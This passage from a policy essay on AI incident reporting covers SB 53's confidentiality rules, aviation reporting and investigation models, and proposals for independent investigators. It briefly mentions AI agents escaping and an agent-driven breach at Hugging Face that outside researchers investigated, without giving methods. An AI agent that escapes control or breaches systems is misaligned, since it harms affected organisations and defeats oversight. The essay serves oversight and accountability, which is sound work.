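Publishing results can also discourage providers from taking on difficult cases. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, hospitals and surgeons improved their scores partly by avoiding very ill patients. David Dranove and three co-authors found that patients' outcomes got worse overall, particularly for the sickest. An AI company that had to publish every incident might similarly withdraw from crisis counselling or medical advice, where failures are common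 but many people benefit. Adjusting rates for the difficulty of each company's cases would reduce that temptation, though this would be hard to do for a chatbot.

### Confidential reports and independent investigation

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The yearly summary must be anonymous and omit trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity. One reason for these limits is that a full account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. Another is to encourage candour, since a report of what failed and what the engineers knew is useful to anyone preventing the next incident but, as Hoefer notes, just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

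Aviation shows how much confidential reports can achieve and under what conditions. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US government then set up a reporting scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The scheme removes names from reports, shares the lessons, and protects pilots from most penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. It doesn't protect them in cases involving crimes or accidents.

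The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety, and does not include deployers such as the lender. It is unclear how the companies use it.

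Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an anonymous summary of their incidents must either be too vague to be useful or make it easy to guess which company it describes. Officials could instead publish the company's name, the kind of harm and what the company has done about it, and keep the technical details secret. The mine and emissions studies suggest that even these basic facts can change how companies behave, as long as readers can compare one company with another.

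Someone outside the company also has to check its account. OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Their report contains a good deal about what the agents did but little about what OpenAI knew and when.

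GovAI proposes to make independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operators, plan repairs that officials would later check, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. In return, GovAI suggests testing "safe harbours", which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly.

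A safe harbour could let companies escape liability just by sending a letter, so its limits matter. US aviation law offers one model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without assigning legal liability, and plaintiffs suing for damages can't use its final reports as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. An investigator of AI incidents working on the same terms could ask engineers why they ignored a warning without deciding who should pay, and victims could still sue.

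CSET would give this work to an independent agency. The agency could set its own questions, which METR and Redwood Research could not, but it would need technical staff and access to models that only the developers hold. It would also need a way to choose its cases. If it acted only on companies' reports, it would learn only about incidents that met the reporting thresholds, mostly from frontier developers. If it could also open cases based on reports from the public, ten complaints from one part of town might be enough for it to request the lender's refusal records.
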